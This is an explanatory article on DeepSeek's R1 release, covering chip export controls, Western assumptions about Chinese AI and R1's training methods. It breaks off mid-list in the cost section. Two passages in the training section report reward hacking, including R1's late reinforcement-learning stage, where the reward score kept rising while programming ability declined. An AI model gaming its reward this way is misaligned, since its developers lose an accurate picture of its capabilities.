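# What DeepSeek's R1 Release Showed About Western Assumptions on Chinese AI

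## What DeepSeek released and why it came as a surprise

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released a language model called R1, which anyone could download for free. R1 came close to the best American models on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, DeepSeek's phone app was the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and the chip designer Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

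R1's release matters to people who study the future of AI as well as to investors. Researchers and policy analysts often write scenarios of how AI might develop, based on assumptions about what companies and governments will do. In many Western scenarios from before 2025, limits on chip sales held China well behind, and China pursued advanced AI in secret and under central state control. R1 came from a private company that published its work, so it gave observers an early chance to check those assumptions against a real case.

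### The basic terms

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run a model. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and a model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December.

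Most American frontier developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. A developer that releases open weights publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or build a product on it. The training data usually stays private. Companies tend to use "open source" loosely for such models. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights.

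A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps and may abandon one approach for another, which takes more compute per question and helps most in mathematics and code. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, previewed the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it is contentious when the outputs come from a competitor.

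### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng started with two university classmates in 2015 to trade by algorithm. High-frequency traders compete to act on news a few billionths of a second before their rivals, so their engineers spend years getting more speed out of chips and the networks between them. Training a large model takes much the same skill. American AI companies also recruit from trading firms for this reason, according to industry sources cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in the weeks after R1.

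High-Flyer also had the chips. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that the hedge fund's stock had grown from a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. According to Financial Times figures cited by CSIS, by mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the most advanced AI chip in the world, and had spent 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on two data centres. Washington had not yet restricted the chip's sale to China, and only four other companies there, all large technology firms, had that many.

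In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory to pursue artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). It spun the laboratory off in July as DeepSeek, with Liang as chief executive. Venture capital investors showed little interest at first because they saw no quick way to get their money back, and High-Flyer funded the company. DeepSeek did not close its Series A round, normally a startup's first large outside investment, until May 2026.

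### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek had released several models before R1, and specialists had noticed them. R1 descends directly from V3, whose weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 25 December 2024 with no announcement or documentation. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the release looked "very significant", pointing to the model's size. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, was smaller, with 405 billion parameters.

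DeepSeek (2024) formally announced V3 on 26 December and gave its size as 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion of them are active at any moment, because V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model in which much of the network consists of many specialised parts and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. This gives V3 the capacity of a very large model at a running cost closer to that of a small one. In the technical report, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, a figure that drew little attention outside the field for the next month.

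DeepSeek had also previewed its reasoning work on 20 November 2024, when it released R1-Lite-Preview, which was free for up to 50 messages a day. The model did about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests, and it showed users its reasoning steps, which OpenAI hid. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reported this at the time, along with DeepSeek's promise to release R1 openly at an unstated date.

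The full model followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek had made it by training V3 further to reason. DeepSeek (2025) described the result as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released it under the MIT License, which lets people copy, modify and sell the work with almost no conditions. The company also released a technical report and six smaller models made by distillation, and it rated the larger ones level with o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model. It changed its terms so that customers could train their own models on R1's outputs.

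R1 was also much cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), while OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much.

### The export controls in force at the time

DeepSeek released R1 in the third year of an American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, setting thresholds for a chip's total processing power and its interconnect speed, which is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because thousands of chips have to work together on one training run.

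Officials knew the rules would stop Nvidia from selling China the A100 and its successor, the H100. They expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. According to CSIS, they were wrong because Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia used these fuses to slow the A100's interconnect without reducing its processing power, creating the A800, which it could lawfully sell in China. The H800, a version of the H100 with a slower interconnect, took only minor redesign.

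Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It closed the gap in October 2023, when new thresholds blocked the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other makers. In the year between, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, though some of those sales were of chips with little use in AI. DeepSeek's researchers reported that they trained V3 on H800s. After October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to fit the tighter limits, and was still selling it there when R1 came out.

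The United States issued two more sets of rules shortly before the release. The first, on 2 December 2024, was aimed at China's ability to make its own AI chips. The Commerce Department restricted exports of more kinds of chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also added 140 entities to its list of organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

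On 13 January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended chip licensing to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. The framework also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, but exempted open models and all but the most advanced closed ones. DeepSeek published R1's weights a week after the announcement. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

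### The week after the release

Investors took a week to react. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17% that day. CSIS puts the loss in market value at more than $600 billion, while TechTarget's *DeepSeek intensifies U.S.-China race for AI supremacy* puts it at nearly $600 billion. The closing prices support the lower figure.

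Investors sold Nvidia shares because DeepSeek's reported costs cast doubt on the belief that competitive AI needs enormous spending on chips, which had supported the company's valuation. On 21 January, the day after R1 appeared, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. DeepSeek, a little-known company, reported training a strong model for less than $6 million, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. People compared the two figures, though they probably do not measure the same thing. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by the time CSIS published its paper, and ChatGPT had retaken its lead in the app rankings.

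Trump told House Republicans that evening that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and that cheaper methods were a good thing. Altman called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and promised better ones from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay the same week that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what the existing trend predicted, and that the case for export controls had become stronger. He also disputed that efficiency would reduce demand for chips, since companies tend to spend whatever they save on training more capable models.

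Some commentators went further and called R1 a fabrication or a Chinese propaganda operation. CSIS flatly rejects this, with good reason. Because DeepSeek had published its weights and methods, researchers at American universities were able to reproduce some of the results within weeks.

### What was surprising about it

Falling costs should not have surprised anyone who followed the field. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and model designs improve performance about threefold a year for a given amount of compute. On that trend, someone would soon match a leading 2024 model for much less money. CSIS concludes that the surprise was who did it. Western observers had expected such advances to come from American laboratories, but this one came from a Chinese team, educated almost entirely in China, that had found some of the techniques itself. CSIS considers it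 the first time a Chinese laboratory had produced breakthroughs at or near the frontier of the most general AI models.

Alan Pelz-Sharpe, founder of the AI analyst firm Deep Analysis, told TechTarget that China had been working on AI for a very long time and was "probably just as good as the U.S. or anybody else". The timing suggests that much of the shock came from increased attention to DeepSeek. The company had shown a reasoning model in November and published V3, with its cost figure, in December, but Nvidia's shares did not fall until late January. The difference by then was that millions of people could try DeepSeek's free app on their phones and compare it with ChatGPT. Specialists were surprised earlier and less, and their reaction is a more useful guide to what R1 revealed about Chinese AI.

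### Later Chinese open-weight releases

Other Chinese companies soon joined DeepSeek. The e-commerce group Alibaba develops Qwen; the startups Moonshot AI and Z.ai develop Kimi and GLM; the phone maker Xiaomi develops MiMo; and the startup MiniMax develops models under its own name. For 2026, the date of Kimi K3 comes from Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and the month of GLM-5.3 from ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, reported that Qwen3.8-Max had launched and that its weights would follow a week later. The September date for V4.1-Flash comes from DeepSeek (2026), and the October update from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

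- April 2025: Qwen3
- June 2025: MiniMax-M1
- July 2025: Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5
- October 2025: MiniMax-M2
- December 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo-V2-Flash
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek-V4 (preview; full versions on 31 July and 13 August)
- 27 July 2026: Kimi K3
- 3 August 2026: Qwen3.8-Max (launch date)
- August 2026: GLM-5.3
- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash
- September 2026: MiMo-V2.6-Pro
- 17 October 2026: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017
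- November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro

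## What Western scenarios assumed about China before R1

By January 2025, Western writers had published a good deal about China and advanced AI, and they disagreed. *Situational Awareness*, the best-known scenario of 2024, said that China had a clear path to catching up with the United States. A congressional commission expected American export controls to help preserve a lead in compute. The head of Anthropic wanted democracies to use such controls to gain a lead, which is not the same as predicting one. The wording of these texts matters because R1 can only count against claims that somebody made.

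The longest is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI employee published in June 2024. He extrapolated two trends, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each of which was growing about threefold a year. He found it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies could then squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into one year and take AI far beyond human level. Aschenbrenner thought that whichever country got there first would hold a decisive military advantage. A two-year lead would give that country time to make the technology safe, but a two-month lead would give it almost none, so the size of China's lag matters a great deal in his scenario.

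Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made its own proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies the "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of the queue.

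*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in the same vein, came out in April 2025, so its authors already knew about R1.

Three assumptions about China run through this literature, openly in some places and by implication in others. Nobody published them in exactly these words, but each is a sentence that evidence could count against:

- Lasting lag: for as long as the United States maintains export controls, the best Chinese models will typically stay a year or more behind the best American ones.
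- Secrecy: Chinese developers will keep the weights and methods of their most capable models to themselves.
- State direction: the Chinese government sets the goals of the country's leading AI developers and decides what people and compute they get.

### A lasting lag under export controls

A capability lag is the time it takes developers in one country to match a new capability in another country's best model. Most people writing in 2024 agreed that China was behind. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) cited New York Times interviews with more than a dozen engineers and industry insiders, who put Chinese companies at least a year behind. It also cited Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said at least two years. Some analysts thought that Baidu's ERNIE Bot and GLM-4, from the company now called Z.ai, had matched GPT-4 on some metrics by June 2024. OpenAI had released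 GPT-4 fifteen months earlier, so even this more generous estimate implied a lag of more than a year.

The Commission also drew on "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a sceptical Foreign Affairs article from June 2023 by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. Their example was WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021 with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Forbes had called it a "bigger, stronger, faster AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that extra parameters do not make a better system unless the developer also increases the data and compute to match. They added that the Chinese researchers who put questions to the model had helped it look stronger than it was. This is good advice for judging any model, and R1 does better by that standard than WuDao did, because outsiders could download R1 and put their own questions to it. But an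 assessment of a Chinese model from 2021 does not predict what Chinese companies would build in 2025.

The Commission based its case for a lasting Chinese lag on compute. OpenAI, Google and Meta were building clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best chips, and the Commission cited analysts who thought this scale was largely out of reach for Chinese companies. It expected export controls to help the United States keep its lead in compute. It also thought China was unlikely to catch up in high-end AI chips at scale with existing technology, because Chinese factories were making advanced chips on older equipment and too many of the chips were faulty.

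These forecasts are about chips and compute. The Commission's key finding on the models themselves was only that the United States "currently leads". The Commission also recorded ways around the export controls. iFlytek, a voice recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. A company in Australia had set up a cloud service on the newer H100, partly to serve Chinese customers. The export rules did not necessarily apply to such rentals, because no chip crosses a border when a customer uses it remotely.

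Aschenbrenner rejected the idea that China would stay behind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on China, he complained that many people, whom he did not name, were complacent because they believed the chip controls had "neutered" the country. He conceded that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and that Yi-34B seemed to have taken nearly all of its architecture from Meta's Llama 2. But he argued that China could close the gap by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

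His argument began with chips. Chinese factories could already make them on a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia had used for the A100, and he thought that was good enough. Huawei's 7-nanometre Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. An H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and was about three times as fast, so A100-level performance cost roughly $7,000 to $8,000 on an H100. China was therefore paying two to three times as much for the same compute.

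Aschenbrenner considered this affordable because fabrication is a small part of a data centre's cost. By his figures, the chip, its memory and its packaging cost Nvidia less than 20% of the price it charges, and chips make up 50 to 60% of a data centre's cost. Taking the higher figures, production is about 12% of the total, so tripling its cost would make the data centre about a quarter more expensive. He thought China could afford even a tenfold increase. By the same figures, that would roughly double the data centre's cost, which is more than he implied, though a determined government might well pay it.

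He was less sure about quantity, calling the number of 7-nanometre chips China could make a "critical open question", though he saw a very reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. He also noted that Chinese chips still used foreign high-bandwidth memory, and wondered why Washington had not restricted it. Washington did so that December.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to matter more than chips for the largest clusters. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and he doubted that American developers could get permission to build that much capacity quickly. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

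Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. By default, he expected Western laboratories to be well ahead in algorithms, an advantage that might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought security at American laboratories was so weak that Chinese agents could easily infiltrate them. Unless the laboratories locked down very soon, he expected China to steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities. If Chinese agents stole the weights of a finished AGI, China would not need to train its own.

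Aschenbrenner rejected the common objection that stolen secrets are of little use without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed them. He argued that this tacit knowledge lies in handling large training runs, which Chinese teams had already shown they could do. He thought a person could explain the additional algorithmic recipe in an hour's phone call.

His scenario allowed for a strong Chinese competitor but gave little weight to the possibility that Chinese researchers would work out the important methods themselves. He wrote that China did not seem to have driven any of the key breakthroughs of recent years. R1 bears most directly on this part of his case, more than on his estimate of how close China could get.

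In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI, Amodei treated the lag as something democracies would have to create. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting advantage to build military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off giving up the competition. He called this his "current guess" at the best approach and wrote that even a temporary advantage would be enough. Such a strategy would be unnecessary if China were sure to stay behind, and the essay commits him only to the claim that withholding chips can delay a rival for long enough to matter.

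The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He also reported that people in these circles sometimes privately called it "crush China."

Others expected the lag to disappear. Omaar (2024), in *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States or overtook it. The study found that export controls had had "limited success" in curbing Chinese AI, according to *US Chokehold on China’s AI Progress ‘Unlikely to Succeed’* (2024), a press report that ITIF republished. Part of the evidence was that Chinese researchers published more than 234,000 AI papers between 2017 and 2022, against about 172,600 from the United States, though the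 American papers received more citations. Paper counts are a weak guide to who will build the best model. The study's observation that Chinese language models were already closing the gap was more relevant, and Omaar was right about the direction.

Few people argued in print for a lasting Chinese lag in AI models. The Commission made a firm claim of a lasting lag in chips and a milder one in compute, while Aschenbrenner and ITIF argued against the idea.

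### Secrecy

Readers of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the Commission could easily infer that China would build its best models in secret, though none of the three wrote this. If AGI calls for a Manhattan Project and China is in the same race, then China would presumably have a secret project of its own.

The Commission came closest to saying so. It wrote of "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" in China to develop advanced models, suggesting that the state was behind companies that claimed to be independent. It also described a closed model that an institute under China's internet regulator had built around Xi Jinping's political philosophy. The Commission took this as a sign that the Communist Party wanted to experiment with central control over AI as a strategic asset. But the model answers from a fixed pool of official documents, so it is weak evidence of how China would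 treat its most capable models.

Aschenbrenner wrote about secrecy mostly as something American laboratories lacked. He wanted them to guard their algorithms and weights against spies, and he imagined the last stage of the American effort taking place inside a secure government facility. He raised the possibility of a secret foreign programme when discussing arms control. He thought a treaty on advanced AI would be unstable, because a country could break it by secretly starting a crash programme and gain a huge edge. He also expected open-source models to struggle to keep up as the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. This forecast was not specific to Chinese models, but it made it seem unlikely that any company would give away a model close to the frontier.

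Before R1, American debates about open models and China were largely about Chinese companies taking from American ones. The Commission reported a concern that open American models were helping Chinese companies catch up faster, and cited a claim that those companies relied almost entirely on American systems. Yet Chinese companies were already publishing the weights of their own models, including Yi and Alibaba's Qwen, which Aschenbrenner mentioned as examples of how much Chinese developers borrowed from abroad.

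The assumption of secrecy was the most weakly held of the three. It came from an analogy with the atomic bomb, and nobody offered much evidence for it. The Commission had changed its emphasis by March 2026, when its researchers' *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026) described China's open models as a strategy that reinforces the country's manufacturing.

### State direction

A government directs an AI effort when it sets the goals and allocates the people and compute. It can also fund, favour or regulate companies while leaving those decisions to their managers. Writers on China often don't distinguish direction from these other forms of involvement.

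The Commission made this assumption more openly than anyone else. It described a "state-centric approach" to technology with roots in the Mao era, when Project 596, a national programme, produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. Its more recent examples included the State Council's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, issued two months after Google's AlphaGo beat China's top Go player. In 2023 the Party announced a new central commission to oversee science and technology.

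Much of the Commission's reporting on AI, however, concerned money and rules. It cited the research firm Rhodium Group's estimate that about 60% of the financing in China's science and technology system came from government-related sources, including tax incentives and off-budget funds. The OECD's narrower count of research spending put the government's share at about 20% in both China and the United States. The Commission also quoted researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found that most of China's state-backed investment funds fell short of their ambitions, partly because of poor management and aversion to risk.

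Chinese regulation was heavy. Before releasing a chatbot, a company had to test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 that it would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. But a company can take state money, pass such tests, and still choose its own research goals.

The Commission counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models in June 2024, a market that did not look like a single national effort. The following month, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that there were "too many" models and that they wasted computing power. A government allocating compute to its chosen project would have had little reason to tolerate this.

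Other observers had already described the field this way. In *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, Triolo and Schaefer (2024) called it "vibrant", with more developers than any country outside the United States. Participants at an Atlantic Council workshop said that China had so many model companies that capital and compute were spread too thin. By August 2024, the internet regulator had approved more than 180 language models for general use. In its summary of Omaar's study, *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), ITIF did credit state funds with helping promising companies in regions that private investors neglected.

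Aschenbrenner's claim was about the future. He thought American companies had so far made a much bigger bet on AI than anyone in China, and he repeatedly wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He expected a similar awakening in China once AI began to automate software engineering and companies started building trillion-dollar clusters. He allowed that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he still wanted Americans to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort." This planning assumption is weaker than a prediction, and it is consistent with China having had no state-directed AGI project in 2024.

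### What one release can test

R1's release was a natural experiment. Nobody designed it as a test, but observers can still use it to check claims about cause or fact. How much they can check depends on the form of the claim.

The secrecy claim, as stated above, is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. It is false if R1 was among China's most capable models and DeepSeek really did publish its weights and methods. DeepSeek's V3 had arguably refuted it a month earlier. The narrower claim that China also has some secret projects could still be true. No public release is evidence against it, because a secret laboratory would look the same from outside whatever DeepSeek published. One release also doesn't show that DeepSeek and its competitors will keep publishing.

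The claim that the state directs every leading Chinese developer would also be false if even one of them chose its own goals and bought its own chips. Judging whether DeepSeek did so requires evidence about its ownership, funding and dealings with officials, because R1 itself is not evidence of who directed the work. Testing the weaker claim that the state directs most leading developers requires a survey of the whole field, in which DeepSeek is one case.

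The claim of a lasting lag is about a trend, so testing it requires comparing a series of models in the same way over several years. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's preview, which would be enough to refute a claim that the lag is always at least a year in every area. But a single short gap could come from one unusually good team or a technique that was easy to reproduce. American companies may also have had stronger unreleased models.

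Judging the export controls is harder still. Even a complete series of lags would not show what Chinese companies would have achieved with unrestricted access to chips, which is the comparison that matters. DeepSeek is also an awkward test case because its parent company had an early stock of A100s and DeepSeek itself used the export-compliant H800. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes analysts' swings between praising and condemning the controls to a lack of agreed measures of success. People who declared the controls a failure or a success in the week after R1 had no such measures to rely on.

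R1 does not test Aschenbrenner's claim about mobilisation. He predicted what the Chinese government would do once it believed that AGI was close, and in January 2025 there was little sign that it believed this. The government might let a private company give away a strong chatbot and still take over that company and lock up its weights if officials came to see the next model as a weapon. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* describes the goal of Chinese policymakers as spreading AI through industry and public services, with no aim of reaching AGI. If so, the effort Aschenbrenner expected had not begun, but this is consistent with his prediction that the government would change its mind.

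## How R1 was trained and what it cost

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 alarmed investors in January 2025. The figure is probably accurate, but it covers a single training run and leaves out the work that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek built R1 in two stages, pre-training and reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model practised predicting the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books, which took just under two months on 2,048 H800 chips. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems, and training made the successful attempts more likely. By DeepSeek's figures, pre-training and the finishing work on V3 took about 95% of the computing time.

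### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Of these methods, the mixture-of-experts design saves the most computation. V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain 256 specialised "experts", which are small blocks of the network. In each of these layers, a router scores how well each expert suits a given token and sends the token to the best eight, along with one expert that handles every token. V3 therefore uses about one in 18 of its parameters on any one token.

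Routers tend to overload a few experts and leave the others idle, along with the chips that hold them. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's routing score slightly, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The adjustment only affects which experts the router picks, so it does not distort what they contribute.

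Multi-head latent attention saves memory. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read, and in a long conversation these can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores only a compressed version of them. With V3's settings, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the saving lower, at about 93%. The technique mostly cuts the cost of running a model, not of pre-training it. It also helps in reinforcement learning, when the model has to write millions of answers.

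V3 also does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits but increases rounding error. A single extreme value in a large table of numbers forces a coarse scale on all the others, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups to limit the effect of each outlier. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests, so the engineers moved the running totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that 8-bit training works at very large scale, but Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been doing it for some time, so DeepSeek may only have been the first to publish.

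The last group of savings dealt with the H800's slow links. The connection between the eight chips in an H800 server runs at less than half the speed of the H100's, and connections between servers are slower still. This slowed DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model because each layer's experts had to be spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and every token's data had to travel to its experts and back, layer after layer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that if all this data went over the links between servers, the outward trips alone would take more than 11 days in the forward pass, the half of training in which the model makes its prediction. All the traffic together could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run.

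DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four servers. The data crosses the slow link once per server, and the chips in that server then share it over their faster connection. A scheduling method called DualPipe lets each chip process one batch of text while moving data for another. The engineers also reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle the traffic and wrote custom low-level instructions for them.

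Even so, Epoch AI calculated that the chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical speed, and was more puzzled that the run was so expensive than that it was so cheap. The estimate is also a useful check on DeepSeek's honesty, because it starts from the model's size and the amount of text. By that measure, the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks, a difference Epoch AI attributes to V3's better design.

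### R1-Zero

Before R1, developers usually trained a model on examples of good human answers, then used reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) skipped the first step because they suspected that human reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, which had only been through pre-training, and called the result R1-Zero.

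The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a computer could check. The model had to write its reasoning and then its answer in separately marked sections. It earned rewards for correct answers and for following this format, but not for how it reasoned. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They also chose not to use a second neural network to grade answers, because a model under heavy training tends to find answers that score well without being correct, a problem known as reward hacking.

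DeepSeek's training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the program gives each one a reward. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's "advantage". Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from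 that question. This is one reason the method needs a strong base model, one that can solve hard problems at least some of the time.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, adds two restraints:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the updated model's probability of writing answer $i$ divided by the old model's. The clip function keeps this ratio within a set range, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much in a single step. $D_i$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

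The standard alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward a half-written answer will earn. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the model may change its approach halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it uses less memory and needs less tuning.

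The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues called this "self-evolution" and highlighted an answer in which the model broke off its reasoning to remark on an "aha moment".

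That description is a little generous. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, both scores and answer lengths jumped. The base model had also seen a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning in pre-training, including some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The researchers themselves concluded that the base model already had much of the potential, which reinforcement learning brought out.

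### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and did badly on tests of following instructions. DeepSeek used it as a source of training material and built R1 from V3's base model in four steps:

1. The team collected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero to several thousand questions. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and the team trained the base model to imitate them.
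2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked answers, added about 200,000 ordinary examples such as writing and translation, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, this time with added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

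The rewards in step 4 came from neural networks, because no simple rule can check whether an essay is helpful. DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. In longer tests, the model's reward kept rising while its programming got worse. This is the reward hacking the team had tried to avoid with R1-Zero.

Making the model readable initially lowered its AIME score, which fell from 77.9% to 59.0% in step 1 and recovered over the next two steps. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about twice V3's 39.2%. The gain over V3 was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the score rose from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking the results takes a long time.

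DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from step 3 to make the six smaller models it released alongside R1. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on the examples, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI pointed out that if a modest amount of imitation is enough to make a reasoning model, OpenAI had a good reason to hide its own models' reasoning.

### The famous sum

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent:

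- Pre-training: 2,664,000 H800 hours
- Extending the length of text the model can handle: 119,000 hours
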